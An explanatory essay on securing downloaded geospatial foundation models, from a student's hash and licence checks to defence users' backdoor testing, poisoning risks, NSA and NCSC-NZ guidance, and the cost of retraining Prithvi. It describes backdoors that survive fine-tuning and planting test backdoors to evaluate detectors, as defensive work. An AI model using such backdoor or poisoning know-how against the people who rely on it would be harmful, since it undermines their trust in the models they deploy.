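A student mapping hedgerows for a dissertation can do enough checks in an afternoon, apart from the labelling. They should download the model from its official page, pin the commit, check the full hash, read the licence and hold out one district for testing. Giving the commit and hash in the dissertation lets others repeat the work. Backdoor tests would be a waste of time without a likely attacker, and the student can wait if the model becomes unavailable.

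The student should still take care when loading the file by setting `weights_only` and refusing repository code, which takes almost no effort. Malware that steals passwords does the same damage whether or not the map is important, and a student's laptop may give an attacker a way into the university's network.

Defence users face well-funded opponents with a clear motive, so tampering is more likely and users should take a backdoor detector's warnings more seriously. An analyst who looks for hidden aircraft should plant a known backdoor in a copy of the encoder and measure how often the chosen detector finds it. The analyst should also check how images reach the model, since an opponent may find it easier to alter the images than the model's weights. The analyst should check the licence early, because the DINOv3 and OlmoEarth licences both restrict military uses.

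NSA wrote its advice partly for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. It recommends that they strongly consider requiring a model's developers to formally certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a fairly weak assurance, since a developer who never looked for poisoned images could honestly sign the certificate. NSA also recommends signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers. These matter more for a defence archive that must stay trustworthy for decades than for a flood model that the agency will replace in three years.

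A defence user should reject a suspicious encoder instead of trying to repair it, because a backdoor can survive full fine-tuning, as the one built by Jin and colleagues does. NCSC-NZ lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes. That may be right for malware hidden in the weights, but it is too optimistic for backdoors like this one.

The same guidance suggests rebuilding a model from its published components and comparing the result with a checksum. This works well for ordinary software but rarely for a large encoder. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training, so two runs would usually produce different weights and hashes even if nobody had tampered with the model.

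A defence ministry could instead train its own encoder, which would remove the risk that someone altered the weights before download. Repeating the pretraining of the 300-million-parameter Prithvi would take about 21,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per hour, that would cost roughly $50,000, plus staff and failed runs, which is a small sum for a ministry. The ministry would still need trustworthy images. The US Air Force is creating a "golden record" of training data to reduce the chance of poisoning, according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*. A similar record for Prithvi would have to cover 4.2 million samples, far too many for people to inspect one by one.
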